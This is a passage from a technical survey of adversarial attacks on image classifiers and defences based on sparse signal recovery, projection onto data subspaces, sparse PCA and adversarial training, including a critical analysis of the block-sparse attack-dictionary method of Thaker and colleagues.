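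In all these experiments, the attacker targeted only the classifier, and the defender then applied the recovery step. An attacker who knows about the recovery step would plan for it. Bafna and colleagues considered this possibility but did not test it. They thought such an attack would be difficult because they believed their defence was not differentiable, which would deprive the attacker of useful gradients. They also suggested starting the algorithm from random estimates to make its output unpredictable. This suggestion conflicts with their theorem, under which every starting point leads to nearly the same answer when the tail is small.

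In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found ways around thirteen published defences, including the sparse Fourier defence. They attacked its recovery step and the classifier as one system, which turned out to be differentiable. Their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels per digit. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for a network with no defence, so the recovery step gave no measurable protection.

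Tramèr and colleagues conclude that anyone who puts a processing step in front of a classifier must test the two together. Gupta and colleagues did not do this. They argue that choosing their method at random makes it difficult to attack the two together, but they don't report trying.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubted the original results, citing a finding that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. No defence could then be expected to keep over 75% accuracy against the best possible 55-pixel attack, although the JSMA results might suggest that this one does.

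### Why the theorem did not protect the labels

The theorem does not apply to these images, so the adaptive attack does not contradict it. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's explicit version of the missing condition is 27ckt < n, where k is the number of coefficients, t is the number of changed pixels, and c is n times the largest squared entry of the basis, which is always at least 1. The condition allows less than one changed pixel for a digit with k = 40, and at most one coefficient when 15 pixels are changed.

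The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Dhaliwal and Hambrook found that recovery often works well even when it isn't met. They suspect that most images and perturbations are easier to separate than the worst case. An adaptive attacker, however, will look for perturbations that are hard to separate from the image.

Choosing a smaller k satisfies the condition but makes the tail larger, and the error bound becomes too loose to guarantee the correct label. With k = 4 and up to three changed pixels, Dhaliwal and Hambrook's error bound for digits averages about 10.2 in the ℓ2 norm. Dense attacks with an average ℓ2 norm of only 1.35 reduced their network's accuracy to 0.9%, so an image within the bound of the true one can easily be misclassified. The actual recovery error averaged 0.19, but in that test the changed pixels and their new values were random.

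The theorem would also give no protection if the attacker changed more than t pixels, as with the patch. This probably does not explain the 2020 result, since 14.8 pixels is well within the range that Bafna and colleagues tested, although Tramèr and colleagues do not state the value of t. They also do not report how far the recovered images were from the originals, so it is unclear whether the recovery step left large errors or the classifier was sensitive to small ones.

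Larger images make the condition easier to meet. Dhaliwal and Hambrook enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 125 by 125 pixels, which allowed k = 275 with one changed pixel. A one-pixel attack reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 0%, and recovery brought it back to 71.8%. This is the best match between theorem and experiment in this line of work, but the attack was again designed without taking the recovery step into account.

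### Adversarial training against sparse attacks

Later work on sparse attacks has had more success with adversarial training, which aims only for the right label. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) tests it on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. The test uses Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines several of the strongest known sparse attacks, some with access to the network's gradients and some without.

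| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 20-step attacks | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| Trade-off loss, 20-step attacks | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| Trade-off loss with two additions, 20-step attacks | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Trade-off loss with two additions, one-step attacks | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

The trade-off loss balances errors on clean images against errors on attacked ones. The two additions are random noise in the training images and soft labels, which spread probability over several classes.

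The table omits basic training with one-step attacks because it gave 0% accuracy under attack. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the choice of pixels: a one-step attack often picks poor locations, so the network learns to resist changes there but remains vulnerable elsewhere. When they varied the size of the changes at the same pixels, the network still resisted most of them. This problem is specific to sparse attacks. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, the corresponding failure comes from changes of the wrong size.

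These accuracies are lower than the 83.0% that Dhaliwal and Hambrook report for CIFAR-10 after correcting attacks on about 18 pixels, but they are much stronger evidence because Sparse-AutoAttack targets the defended network itself. A better attack could still lower them, whereas defences that certify a label by voting give a guarantee. Zhong and colleagues plan to extend their method to perturbations confined to patches, columns or other fixed shapes.

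## What is lost when the perturbation is dense

When an attacker changes only a few pixels, the untouched ones can be enough to determine the clean signal. A dense attack leaves few or no pixels untouched, so the defender can generally recover the clean signal only approximately, even if that signal is exactly sparse. The error depends on the size of the perturbation.

### The part of δ that looks like clean signal

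Suppose the clean signals form a known subspace S of dimension k. Every perturbation is the sum of a part δ_in inside S and a part δ_out perpendicular to S. The projection of x' onto S, meaning the point of S nearest to x', is x + δ_in. Projecting therefore removes δ_out and leaves the error δ_in.

The defender can't find δ_in from x', because x + δ_in is also a possible clean signal. If the attacker had started there and added only δ_out, which is no longer than δ, the defender would have received the same input. An ℓ2 limit of ε on δ helps a little, since by Pythagoras's theorem

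‖δ_in‖₂² ≤ ε² − ‖δ_out‖₂²

The defender can measure δ_out, so this limits the length of δ_in, but its direction within S remains unknown.

For example, take a flat image of four pixels with grey level 0.5, and let S be the set of all flat images. The attacker moves every pixel up or down by 0.1, so δ always has ℓ2 norm 0.2 and ℓ∞ norm 0.1. Projection onto S replaces each pixel with the average of the four.

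| δ | Length of δ_in | Grey level after projection | Grey levels that fit ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.2 | Grey levels that fit ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, projection gets the grey level wrong, but the ℓ∞ limit determines it, because the attacked pixels are 0.6 and 0.4 and only 0.5 is within 0.1 of both. The same can happen in a larger image if the attacker uses the full ℓ∞ budget at every pixel. The clean signal is then unique unless S contains a nonzero vector whose nonzero entries all have the same signs as the corresponding entries of δ. Such a vector is very unlikely to exist if the signs of δ are random and S is a typical subspace with dimension well below n/2. But an attacker can choose signs that match a vector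 in S, as in the first row. The argument also requires clean images to lie almost exactly in S, and photographs don't.

How much of δ lies in S depends on how δ was chosen. A random perturbation has on average k/n of its squared length in S, or about √(k/n) of its length. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 entries, and a subspace of dimension 50, this is 13% of the length, so projection removes most of the noise. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can put the whole perturbation in S. An ℓ∞ limit restricts the attacker only slightly. If the attacker changes each pixel of a grey image by ε, with the signs of a single cosine atom, at least about 81% of the perturbation's length lies along that atom.

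The attacker doesn't need to calculate S to keep the perturbation inside it. If the defender projects every input onto S before classifying it, moving the input perpendicular to S has no effect on the output. The gradient of the combined system therefore lies in S, and so does the perturbation from an ℓ2 attack that follows this gradient.

### What stable recovery guarantees

A defender who assumes sparsity usually doesn't know which atoms the clean signal uses. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, study a version of the earlier ℓ1 program that allows for a dense error:

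minimise ‖c‖₁ subject to ‖x' − Dc‖₂ ≤ ε

Their condition on D requires small groups of atoms to be nearly perpendicular. Let r_s be the smallest number such that, for every c with at most s nonzero coefficients, the squared length of Dc is between 1 − r_s and 1 + r_s times that of c. If r_3k + 3r_4k < 2 and c is k-sparse, the solution ĉ satisfies

‖ĉ − c‖₂ ≤ Cε

The constant C is about 8.82 when r_4k is 1/5, and about 10.47 when it is 1/4. With ε = 0, recovery is exact.

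The proof uses two facts about the error h = ĉ − c. First, Dĉ and Dc are both within ε of x', so Dh has length at most 2ε. Second, ĉ has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all the candidates, so the entries of h outside the atoms that c uses have a total absolute value no larger than that of the entries on those atoms. Most of h is therefore concentrated on a few atoms, and the condition on D then prevents h from being much longer than Dh.

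For signals that are only approximately sparse, the bound has a second term. With r_4k = 1/5, the error is at most about 12.04ε plus 8.77/√k times the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients outside the k largest.

Candes and colleagues also explain why no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary perturbations. Even if the defender knows exactly which atoms c uses, the best fit to those atoms has an error of about ε when δ lies in the subspace they span, which is the δ_in problem again.

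The theorem is designed for problems with far fewer measurements than unknowns, such as reconstructing a medical scan from incomplete data, where it is hard to keep a small error from growing out of control. An attacked image is a much easier case, because the defender has a value for every pixel. Returning x' unchanged gives an error of at most ε, while the ℓ1 program guarantees only 2ε for the image Dĉ, by the first fact in the proof. No recovery method can improve on ε in the worst case, because x' may be the midpoint of two clean signals that are 2ε apart.

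The limits used in attack research make these errors large. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on 3,072 entries allows an ℓ2 length of up to √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74, and a budget of 0.3 on a 784-pixel digit allows 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. MNIST pixels are usually reported to have a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, which gives a typical digit a length of about 9.4, so the attack can be almost as long as the digit. With C = 8.82, the error bound is 8.82 × 8.4 ≈ 74. Any two 784-pixel images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart, so every such image satisfies the bound.

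For CIFAR-10 the same constant gives about 15. Dhaliwal and Hambrook report that attacks with an average length of 0.12 reduced their network's accuracy on these photographs from 84.9% to 8.7%. Even an error of 1.74 is therefore far too large to guarantee the right label.

### Sparse and dense attacks compared

Dhaliwal and Hambrook extended Bafna and colleagues' defence against sparse attacks to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, using an orthonormal basis in both cases. In their main results below, c is n times the largest squared entry of the basis, as before, and η bounds the largest coefficient of δ in that basis.

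| Limit on δ | Method | Assumptions | Bound on the ℓ2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: at most t pixels | Iterative hard thresholding | 27ckt < n | A constant times the tail |
| ℓ2: length at most ε | The ℓ1 program above | x exactly k-sparse, any k | 6ε |
| ℓ∞: at most ε per pixel | Modified Dantzig selector | x exactly k-sparse, any k | 6√k η |

Only the ℓ0 bound is independent of the size of the perturbation. The other two grow with it, even when the clean image is exactly sparse.

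Sparsity contributes nothing to the ℓ2 bound, which is the same for every k, including k = n, where every vector is k-sparse. The bound is also three times larger than necessary. An orthonormal basis preserves lengths, so the 2ε bound for the image also applies to the coefficients.

In an orthonormal basis, the solution to the ℓ1 program is soft thresholding, which moves every coefficient of x' towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. The amount is set so that the total change has length ε. This removes many small coefficients but also shrinks the large ones that describe the clean image.

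The Dantzig selector also looks for the coefficients with the smallest ℓ1 norm, but it lets each one change by at most η. Dhaliwal and Hambrook add the condition that no pixel changes by more than ε, because η can be as large as √n ε and the original method could then return an image that looks nothing like the clean one. Uniform brightening, for example, makes η this large by putting the whole perturbation into one coefficient. For a digit with ε = 0.3 and k = 40, η is then 8.4 and the bound on the recovery error is about 319. Even with random signs, the largest coefficient is typically about 1 and the bound about 38, which is still more than the greatest possible distance between two images, 28. The added condition gives a better bound of 2ε per pixel, or a distance of 16.8, but this is twice the largest possible error in the attacked image.

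The accuracies, given as percentages, are much better than the bounds. The ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks are Carlini and Wagner's, and the ℓ∞ attack repeatedly steps in the direction of the gradient's sign.

| Images | Attack | Average size | Clean | Attacked | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ℓ0 | 15 pixels | 98.8 | 0.9 | 84.2 |
| Digits | ℓ2 | 1.35 | 99.2 | 0.9 | 92.4 |
| Digits | ℓ∞ | 0.15 | 99.2 | 4.9 | 74.7 |
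| Clothing | ℓ0 | 16 pixels | 91.8 | 5.3 | 84.1 |
| Clothing | ℓ2 | 0.61 | 90.3 | 5.4 | 78.3 |
| Clothing | ℓ∞ | 0.15 | 90.3 | 5.3 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 18 pixels | 84.9 | 8.7 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.12 | 84.9 | 8.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.015 | 84.9 | 7.4 | 49.4 |

Dhaliwal and Hambrook expected the weaker results against ℓ∞ attacks, because the perturbations can have a large ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, changing each entry by at most 0.015 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.83, about seven times the average for the ℓ2 attack.

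The method could have reached its high accuracies against ℓ2 attacks without recovering x. Carlini and Wagner's attack ends close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can restore the label while leaving almost all of δ in place, as Morimoto and colleagues' second attack showed.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook also did not test an attack designed for the recovery step. They argue that such an attack would be difficult against the ℓ1 program and the Dantzig selector because recovery involves solving an optimisation problem. This argument is unconvincing for the ℓ2 defence, since soft thresholding is a simple operation through which an attacker can compute gradients.

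### Do real attacks leave the data's subspace?

Projection could still be useful if only a small part of a real attack's perturbation lay in S. Images don't form a flat subspace, so research on this question usually refers to a data manifold, a curved, low-dimensional surface that clean images lie on or near.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They then attacked a classifier with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. For each attacked image, they searched the transformations of the same letter and font for the closest match, which was almost always the original image. The distance from the attacked image to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of δ, which suggests that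 the attack had left the manifold almost perpendicularly. A defender could not run this search directly, because it requires knowing the correct letter and font.

They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image by the subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours. But a random perturbation of a 784-pixel image would look similar, with about 97% of its length outside a 50-dimensional subspace. For the six-dimensional manifold of transformed letters, with the font and letter fixed, the figure is 99.6%. The experiments show that ordinary attacks don't concentrate on the manifold, but they are weak evidence that attacks avoid it more than random noise does.

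Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A well-trained network has a loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold near x, so moving along it barely changes the loss. The gradient must then be perpendicular to the manifold. Attacks that use only the signs of the gradient don't always produce a perpendicular perturbation. For flat four-pixel images, the gradient (3, −1, −1, −1) is perpendicular to S because its entries add up to zero. Its signs are (1, −1, −1, −1), and the component of that vector in S is half as long as the vector itself.

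Attacks can also stay on the manifold. In the same study, Stutz and colleagues found such attacks by changing the parameters that generate an image instead of its pixels. For the letters, these parameters were the shift, rotation and so on. For real images, they were a short list of numbers from which a trained network generates images of one class. These attacks were much harder to find than attacks on pixels, and they made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. More training data made them less successful but had little effect on attacks on pixels, so Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold attacks as ordinary classification errors. On-manifold attacks are the hardest case for separating x from δ, because the attacked image is itself a plausible clean image.

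*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains why networks are vulnerable outside S. Gradient training changes the first-layer weights only by adding combinations of the training inputs. If all those inputs lie in S, the part of the weights perpendicular to S keeps its random starting values, so the network still responds to input changes in directions that are absent from the training data.

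Melamed and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and standard starting weights. Let a be the share of hidden units that are active for a clean input, and p the share of dimensions perpendicular to S. With high probability, the part of the gradient perpendicular to S has length at least √(ap/2), which is 0.47 when a = 0.5 and p = 0.9. They also prove that a small perturbation in a single direction perpendicular to S can reverse the label of many inputs. This second theorem requires n − k ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²n), where m is the number of hidden units. For a 784-pixel image, that allows at most three hidden units. They attribute this requirement to their method of proof.

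Smaller starting weights reduce the problem, as does penalizing large weights during training. In one experiment, three-layer networks with starting weights of different sizes were trained on handwritten digits projected onto the 32 directions in which the digits vary most. When the starting weights were smaller, attackers needed larger perturbations, whether they could move only perpendicular to S or in any direction. For attacks confined to S, the size of the starting weights made almost no difference.

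Real images also lie only near a subspace. The 98 directions in which CIFAR-10 photographs vary most account for 90% of their variance, and 86 directions account for the same share in MNIST. With a pixel standard deviation of about 0.25, the remaining 10% gives a typical CIFAR-10 photograph a component of length about 4 outside the subspace, over thirty times the average length of the successful ℓ2 attacks above. Projection removes this component together with δ_out, and the defender can't tell which part of what was removed came from the attacker.

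More recent work suggests that attackers can choose how far their inputs lie from the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, reports that attacks push the models' internal representations of images into directions that clean data rarely use. This supports the older findings, though for representations rather than pixels. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes an image attack that uses simple operations such as resizing to stay closer to the manifold within the same size limit. The attack is designed to work on networks the attacker has no access to, but it would also leave a projection defence with less to remove.

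### Weakening an attack without separating it

Sparsity can also help a classifier in a more limited way, by reducing the effect of δ on the output without estimating x or δ. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, test this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most. They replace each image x with a shorter vector Wx, whose entries measure x along those directions, and train a small network on Wx. Each direction generally uses most of the pixels in ordinary PCA, but sparse PCA adds a penalty that sets most of the pixel weights to zero, leaving about 5% of them in each direction for images of digits.

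The argument is simplest for a linear classifier with the score u·Wx. An attack changes this score by (Wᵀu)·δ, which under an ℓ∞ limit is at most ε‖Wᵀu‖₁. The attack therefore cannot change the label if the score is further than this from the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier uses a single direction of length 1. If the direction is spread evenly over 784 pixels, its ℓ1 norm is 28, and an attack with ε = 0.1 can change the score by up to 2.8. If it is spread evenly over only 39 pixels, the norm is about 6.2 and the largest change is 0.62.

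Steunou and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with grey images of aeroplanes and frogs. They kept between 100 and 200 directions and compared networks with nearly equal accuracy on clean images. The gradient attacks targeted the whole system, including W, which is a fairer test than attacking the classifier alone. Under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, accuracy on digits fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to random guessing with ordinary PCA. The difference was even clearer under iterative attacks. Sparse PCA had only a slight advantage against an attack that used no gradients.

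The theory explains these results only in part. A classifier that combines 100 sparse directions, each with about 39 pixels, has about five weights per pixel, so Wᵀu can be dense again and its ℓ1 norm large. For ℓ2 attacks, sparsity does not reduce the factor by which W can stretch a perturbation, contrary to what Steunou and colleagues claim. This factor is exactly 1 in ordinary PCA and at least 1 in sparse PCA as they define it, because each direction still has length 1. Their ℓ2 experiments favour sparse PCA, especially on the photographs, so something else must explain the advantage. Their ℓ2 budgets reached only 0.2, while the successful ℓ2 attacks on digits in Dhaliwal and Hambrook's tests averaged 1.35.

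Steunou and colleagues note that their exact guarantees cover only linear classifiers, but the networks they tested are nonlinear. The guarantees also assume that sparsity doesn't move clean inputs closer to the decision boundary. They tested only small networks and at most 200 directions, and they leave combining the method with adversarial training to future work. On digits, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had already kept over 89% accuracy against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

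## Describing a dense attack as a sparse combination of known attacks

The error bounds for dense attacks are large because they allow δ to be any vector within the size limit. But most attackers run a standard algorithm on the network, and a defender who has the network can run the same algorithm on the training images. Thaker and colleagues use the resulting perturbations as a dictionary. If a new perturbation is a combination of a few groups of known ones, it is sparse in that dictionary even when it changes every pixel.

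### A block for each class and attack

The model is

x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

The columns of D_s are clean training images, grouped into one block per class. The columns of D_a, the attack dictionary, are perturbations computed for training images, grouped into one block for each combination of class and attack type. The attack types are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). Every column has length 1, so the attack dictionary stores the direction of each perturbation but not its size.

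Suppose the clean image shows a 7 and the attacker used the ℓ2 attack. Ideally, c_s is then nonzero only in the block of 7s, and c_a only in the block of ℓ2 attacks on 7s. The positions of the nonzero blocks give the label and the attack type, and the products D_s c_s and D_a c_a give x and δ.

For MNIST, each block has 200 columns, so D_s has 2,000 and D_a has 6,000. An image has 784 pixels, which gives 784 equations for 8,000 unknowns. If a solution exists, the set of all solutions has at least 7,216 dimensions. Limiting the number of blocks rules out most of these solutions. One clean block and one attack block have 400 columns together, and if these columns are linearly independent, their coefficients are unique.

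However, the defender doesn't know which two blocks to use. If the 400 columns in each pair of blocks are independent, the spans of two pairs from different classes need 800 dimensions to intersect only at zero, by the same reasoning as the earlier count for subspaces of dimension 200. The input space has 16 fewer, so the spans share at least 16 dimensions, and an input in this overlap fits both classes. Most inputs may still lie far from any overlap. If the defender knows the class but not the attack type, the two pairs have only 600 distinct columns, so this count doesn't rule out a unique answer.

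### Does a new attack fit in its block?

The model needs an attack on a new image to be a combination of attacks of the same type on training images of the same class. Thaker and colleagues argue for this in five steps:

1. As noted earlier, a ReLU network is linear, apart from a constant, within each region of its input space.
2. Within a region, the gradient of the loss is therefore a fixed matrix P times a vector with one entry per class.
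3. The gradient at a new image is a combination of the gradients at training images in the same region.
4. The region contains a training image, and all training images in it belong to one class.
5. Attacks are computed from gradients, so the new attack is a combination of the attacks in one block.

Thaker and colleagues say in their conference slides that they demonstrated the conclusion theoretically. A follow-up paper that uses a generative model, *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023), treats it as proved. The first two steps of the argument are sound, but the other three have gaps.

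Step 3 needs enough training images in the region. The networks use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The vector in step 2 is then the network's list of probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. Its entries sum to zero, so with r classes the gradients in a region span at most r − 1 dimensions, and each training image supplies only one direction.

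One image is enough for two classes but not for three. Suppose class A is correct, and the network gives A, B and C the probabilities (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) at the training image and (0.8, 0.05, 0.15) at the new one. Subtracting the label vector (1, 0, 0) gives (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05) and (−0.2, 0.05, 0.15), which are not multiples of each other. In the worst case, the argument requires nine training images in the region for ten digits and 37 for 38 faces. Fewer may give a good approximation if a single wrong class receives nearly all the remaining probability.

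Step 4 needs large regions, but ordinary training produces very small ones. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) reports that in an ordinarily trained four-layer network for handwritten digits, 10,000 test images fell into 10,000 different regions, and the median ℓ2 distance from an image to the edge of its region was 0.0006. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also describes the regions of ordinarily trained networks as small. A new image is therefore unlikely to share a region with any of the 2,000 in the dictionary.

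Thaker and colleagues rely on the 2019 paper's finding that special training can enlarge the regions, but describe only ordinary training for their own networks. The enlargement was also limited. The test images still occupied 9,986 regions when the network's accuracy stayed at 98%, and 8,523 when it fell by one percentage point.

They cite *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) for the claim that a region contains only one class. One of that paper's examples is a counterexample if a region includes its edge. The network has to sort the corners of a square into two classes, with opposite corners in the same class. One of its three regions contains a corner from one class and, on its edge, both corners from the other. In the network with 8,523 regions, some regions also contained digits that look alike, such as 1s and 7s. Larger regions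 therefore make a new image more likely to share a region with a training image, but they are also more likely to mix classes. Mixing matters because gradients for different correct labels in the same region lie in the same space of r − 1 dimensions, so the attack blocks of those classes may overlap.

Step 5 depends on the norm. A one-step ℓ2 attack is the gradient rescaled, so it preserves any linear relation between gradients, which the other two attacks don't. In this three-pixel example, the new image's gradient is the sum of two training gradients.

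| | Training image 1 | Training image 2 | New image | New attack is a combination of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attack (the gradient, up to scale) | (3, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, 3) | (2, 4, 2) | Yes |
| ℓ∞ attack (signs) | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | No |
| ℓ1 attack (largest entry) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | No |

Larger images make the problem with signs worse. If we gradually turn one gradient into another, the entries where their signs differ flip, usually one at a time, and each flip changes the sign vector at a new pixel. Two gradients whose signs differ at 300 pixels can therefore produce sign vectors that span 301 dimensions, although all the gradients lie in one plane. A block with 200 columns cannot span all of these sign vectors.

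The argument also covers only one gradient, while the attacks on digits took 100 or 200 steps. Each ℓ2 step had length 0.1, over 150 times the median distance to the nearest edge in the measurements above. An attack may go further in other directions before crossing an edge, but even one step probably ends in another region, where P is different. If PGD starts from a random point, the perturbation also contains part of that random initial offset.

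The argument therefore supports the model for one-step ℓ2 attacks on networks with large regions, but the experiments use other attacks. The model may still be approximately right if nearby regions often have similar matrices, because attacks on training images in other regions could then approximate a new attack. Sattelberg and colleagues' results suggest that nearby regions are often similar in this way, since they could group many regions together and keep much of a network's accuracy.

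A direct test would project new perturbations onto the correct block and measure the length of the residual. For comparison, projecting onto a random 200-dimensional subspace would leave about 86% of the original length. Thaker and colleagues don't report this measurement. A good fit to the whole attack dictionary would prove little, because its 6,000 columns can probably reproduce almost any perturbation of 784 pixels.

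### Choosing the blocks

If δ comes from a single attack and its class matches that of x, digits allow only 30 pairs of blocks and 38 faces allow 114. A defender could fit x' to each pair by least squares. Thaker and colleagues instead solve a convex problem that doesn't fix the number of blocks in advance:

minimise Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂ subject to x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

Here c_s[i] contains the coefficients for clean images of class i, and c_a[i][j] those for attacks of type j on class i. The objective is the block norm, which is the sum of the blocks' ℓ2 norms. The earlier coefficient vectors (0, 0, 2, −1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0), each divided into three blocks of two, both have an ℓ1 norm of 3. The block norm is √5 ≈ 2.24 for the first, which uses one block, and 3 for the second, which uses two. Minimising the block norm therefore favours using few blocks, but not using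 few coefficients within a block.

Real images don't fit the dictionaries exactly, so the version used in practice allows an error:

minimise ½‖x' − D_s c_s − D_a c_a‖₂² + λ_s Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + λ_a Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂

If the weights λ_s and λ_a are too large, every coefficient is zero. If they are too small, the solution uses many blocks.

The algorithm chooses the weights as it goes and works with only a few blocks at a time, called the active set. It relies on a property of the solution: a clean block can stay at zero only if the inner products of its columns with the residual, the part of x' not yet explained, have an ℓ2 norm of at most λ_s. The same holds for attack blocks and λ_a. Each round has four steps:

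1. Compute the residual, which is x' itself in the first round.
2. Find the clean block and the attack block whose inner products with the residual have the largest norms, and add both to the active set.
3. Set λ_s and λ_a to a fixed fraction of those two norms.
4. Solve the problem using only the active blocks.

The algorithm stops when the active set no longer grows. The first round involves 400 columns instead of 8,000.

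The result may still include several classes. For each class, a final rule keeps that class's part of D_s c_s and all of D_a c_a, then picks the class that leaves the smallest residual. It then compares that class's three attack blocks in the same way, so picking the wrong class can also lead to the wrong attack type.

### When the correct blocks cost least

The correct blocks for an input x' are the clean block and the attack block that generated it. By Proposition 5.1, the convex problem recovers the correct blocks for every input if and only if representing an input with its correct blocks always gives a strictly smaller total block norm than representing it with wrong ones.

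The proof that this is sufficient replaces the wrong blocks with correct ones. Suppose an optimal solution uses some wrong blocks, and let v be their combined contribution to x'. Both x' and the contribution of the correct blocks lie in the span of the correct blocks, so v does too. The correct blocks can then represent v with a lower objective value, which contradicts the solution's optimality.

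Theorem 5.5 turns the comparison of costs into a comparison of angles. With one column per block, the angular distance from a vector to a set of columns is its angle to the nearest column, where a column and its negative count as the same. The covering radius of the set is the largest such angle for any vector in its span. The theorem requires

covering radius of the correct columns < angular distance from the correct span to the wrong columns

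For example, let the correct clean column be (1, 0, 0) and the correct attack column (0, 1, 0). The vector in their plane farthest from both is (1, 1, 0), so the covering radius is 45°. A wrong column (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 53° from the plane, which is more than 45°, so the condition holds. If the attack column were (0.8, 0.6, 0), only 37° from the clean one, the covering radius would be 72° and the condition would fail. The condition is easiest to satisfy when the correct columns are well spread over their span and the wrong columns are far from that span.

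In the proof, a covering radius of γ means that the correct blocks can represent x' with an objective value of at most ‖x'‖₂/cos γ. If every wrong column is at an angle of at least θ to x', any representation by wrong blocks has an objective value of at least ‖x'‖₂/cos θ. When γ is less than θ, the first bound is smaller than the second, so the correct blocks give the lower objective value.

For blocks with m columns, the definition of the angle from a unit vector v changes to

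cos θ = (1/√m) × the largest value of ‖Bᵀv‖₂ over the blocks B

where Bᵀv lists the inner products of v with the columns of B.

Theorem 5.8 keeps the covering radius but measures the angular distance from fewer vectors, called dual points. These are the extreme points of the set of vectors v in the correct span with ‖Bᵀv‖₂ ≤ √m for both correct blocks B. For the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), that set is a square with corners (±1, ±1, 0). A wrong column (0.8, 0, 0.6) is 37° from the plane, which is too close for Theorem 5.5 to give a guarantee, but it is 56° from the nearest corner, which is far enough for Theorem 5.8 to give one.

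### Blocks missing from the comparison

Proposition 5.1 defines the wrong blocks as the clean blocks of other classes and the attack blocks of other types. This omits the attack blocks of the right type from other classes, which for digits are nine of the 40 blocks, or 1,800 columns. Both theorems have the same omission, although solutions to the convex problem can use the missing blocks.

A small example shows that the omission matters. There are two classes and one attack type, with one column per block.

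| | Clean column | Attack column |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Class 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The covering radius is 45° for both classes. For class 1, the only listed wrong column is (0, 0, 1), which is at 90° to the plane. For class 2, it is (1, 0, 0), which is at 53° to the plane. The conditions of Theorems 5.5 and 5.8 therefore hold for both classes.

Let x = (3, 0, 0) and δ = (0, 4, 0), so x' = (3, 4, 0). The correct blocks give an objective value of 3 + 4 = 7. The attack column of class 2 can represent x' by itself with an objective value of 5, so the convex problem returns a blank clean image and an attack on the wrong class. Adding a second attack type in two new perpendicular dimensions doesn't change this.

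Including the missing blocks repairs the proofs but makes the conditions harder to meet. If the 400 columns in each pair of blocks are linearly independent, the conditions can hold for at most three of the digit dictionaries' 30 pairs, all from one class. This is because the spans of any two pairs from different classes overlap in at least 16 dimensions, and the conditions would require an input in that overlap to have a strictly lower objective value with each pair than with the other, which is impossible.

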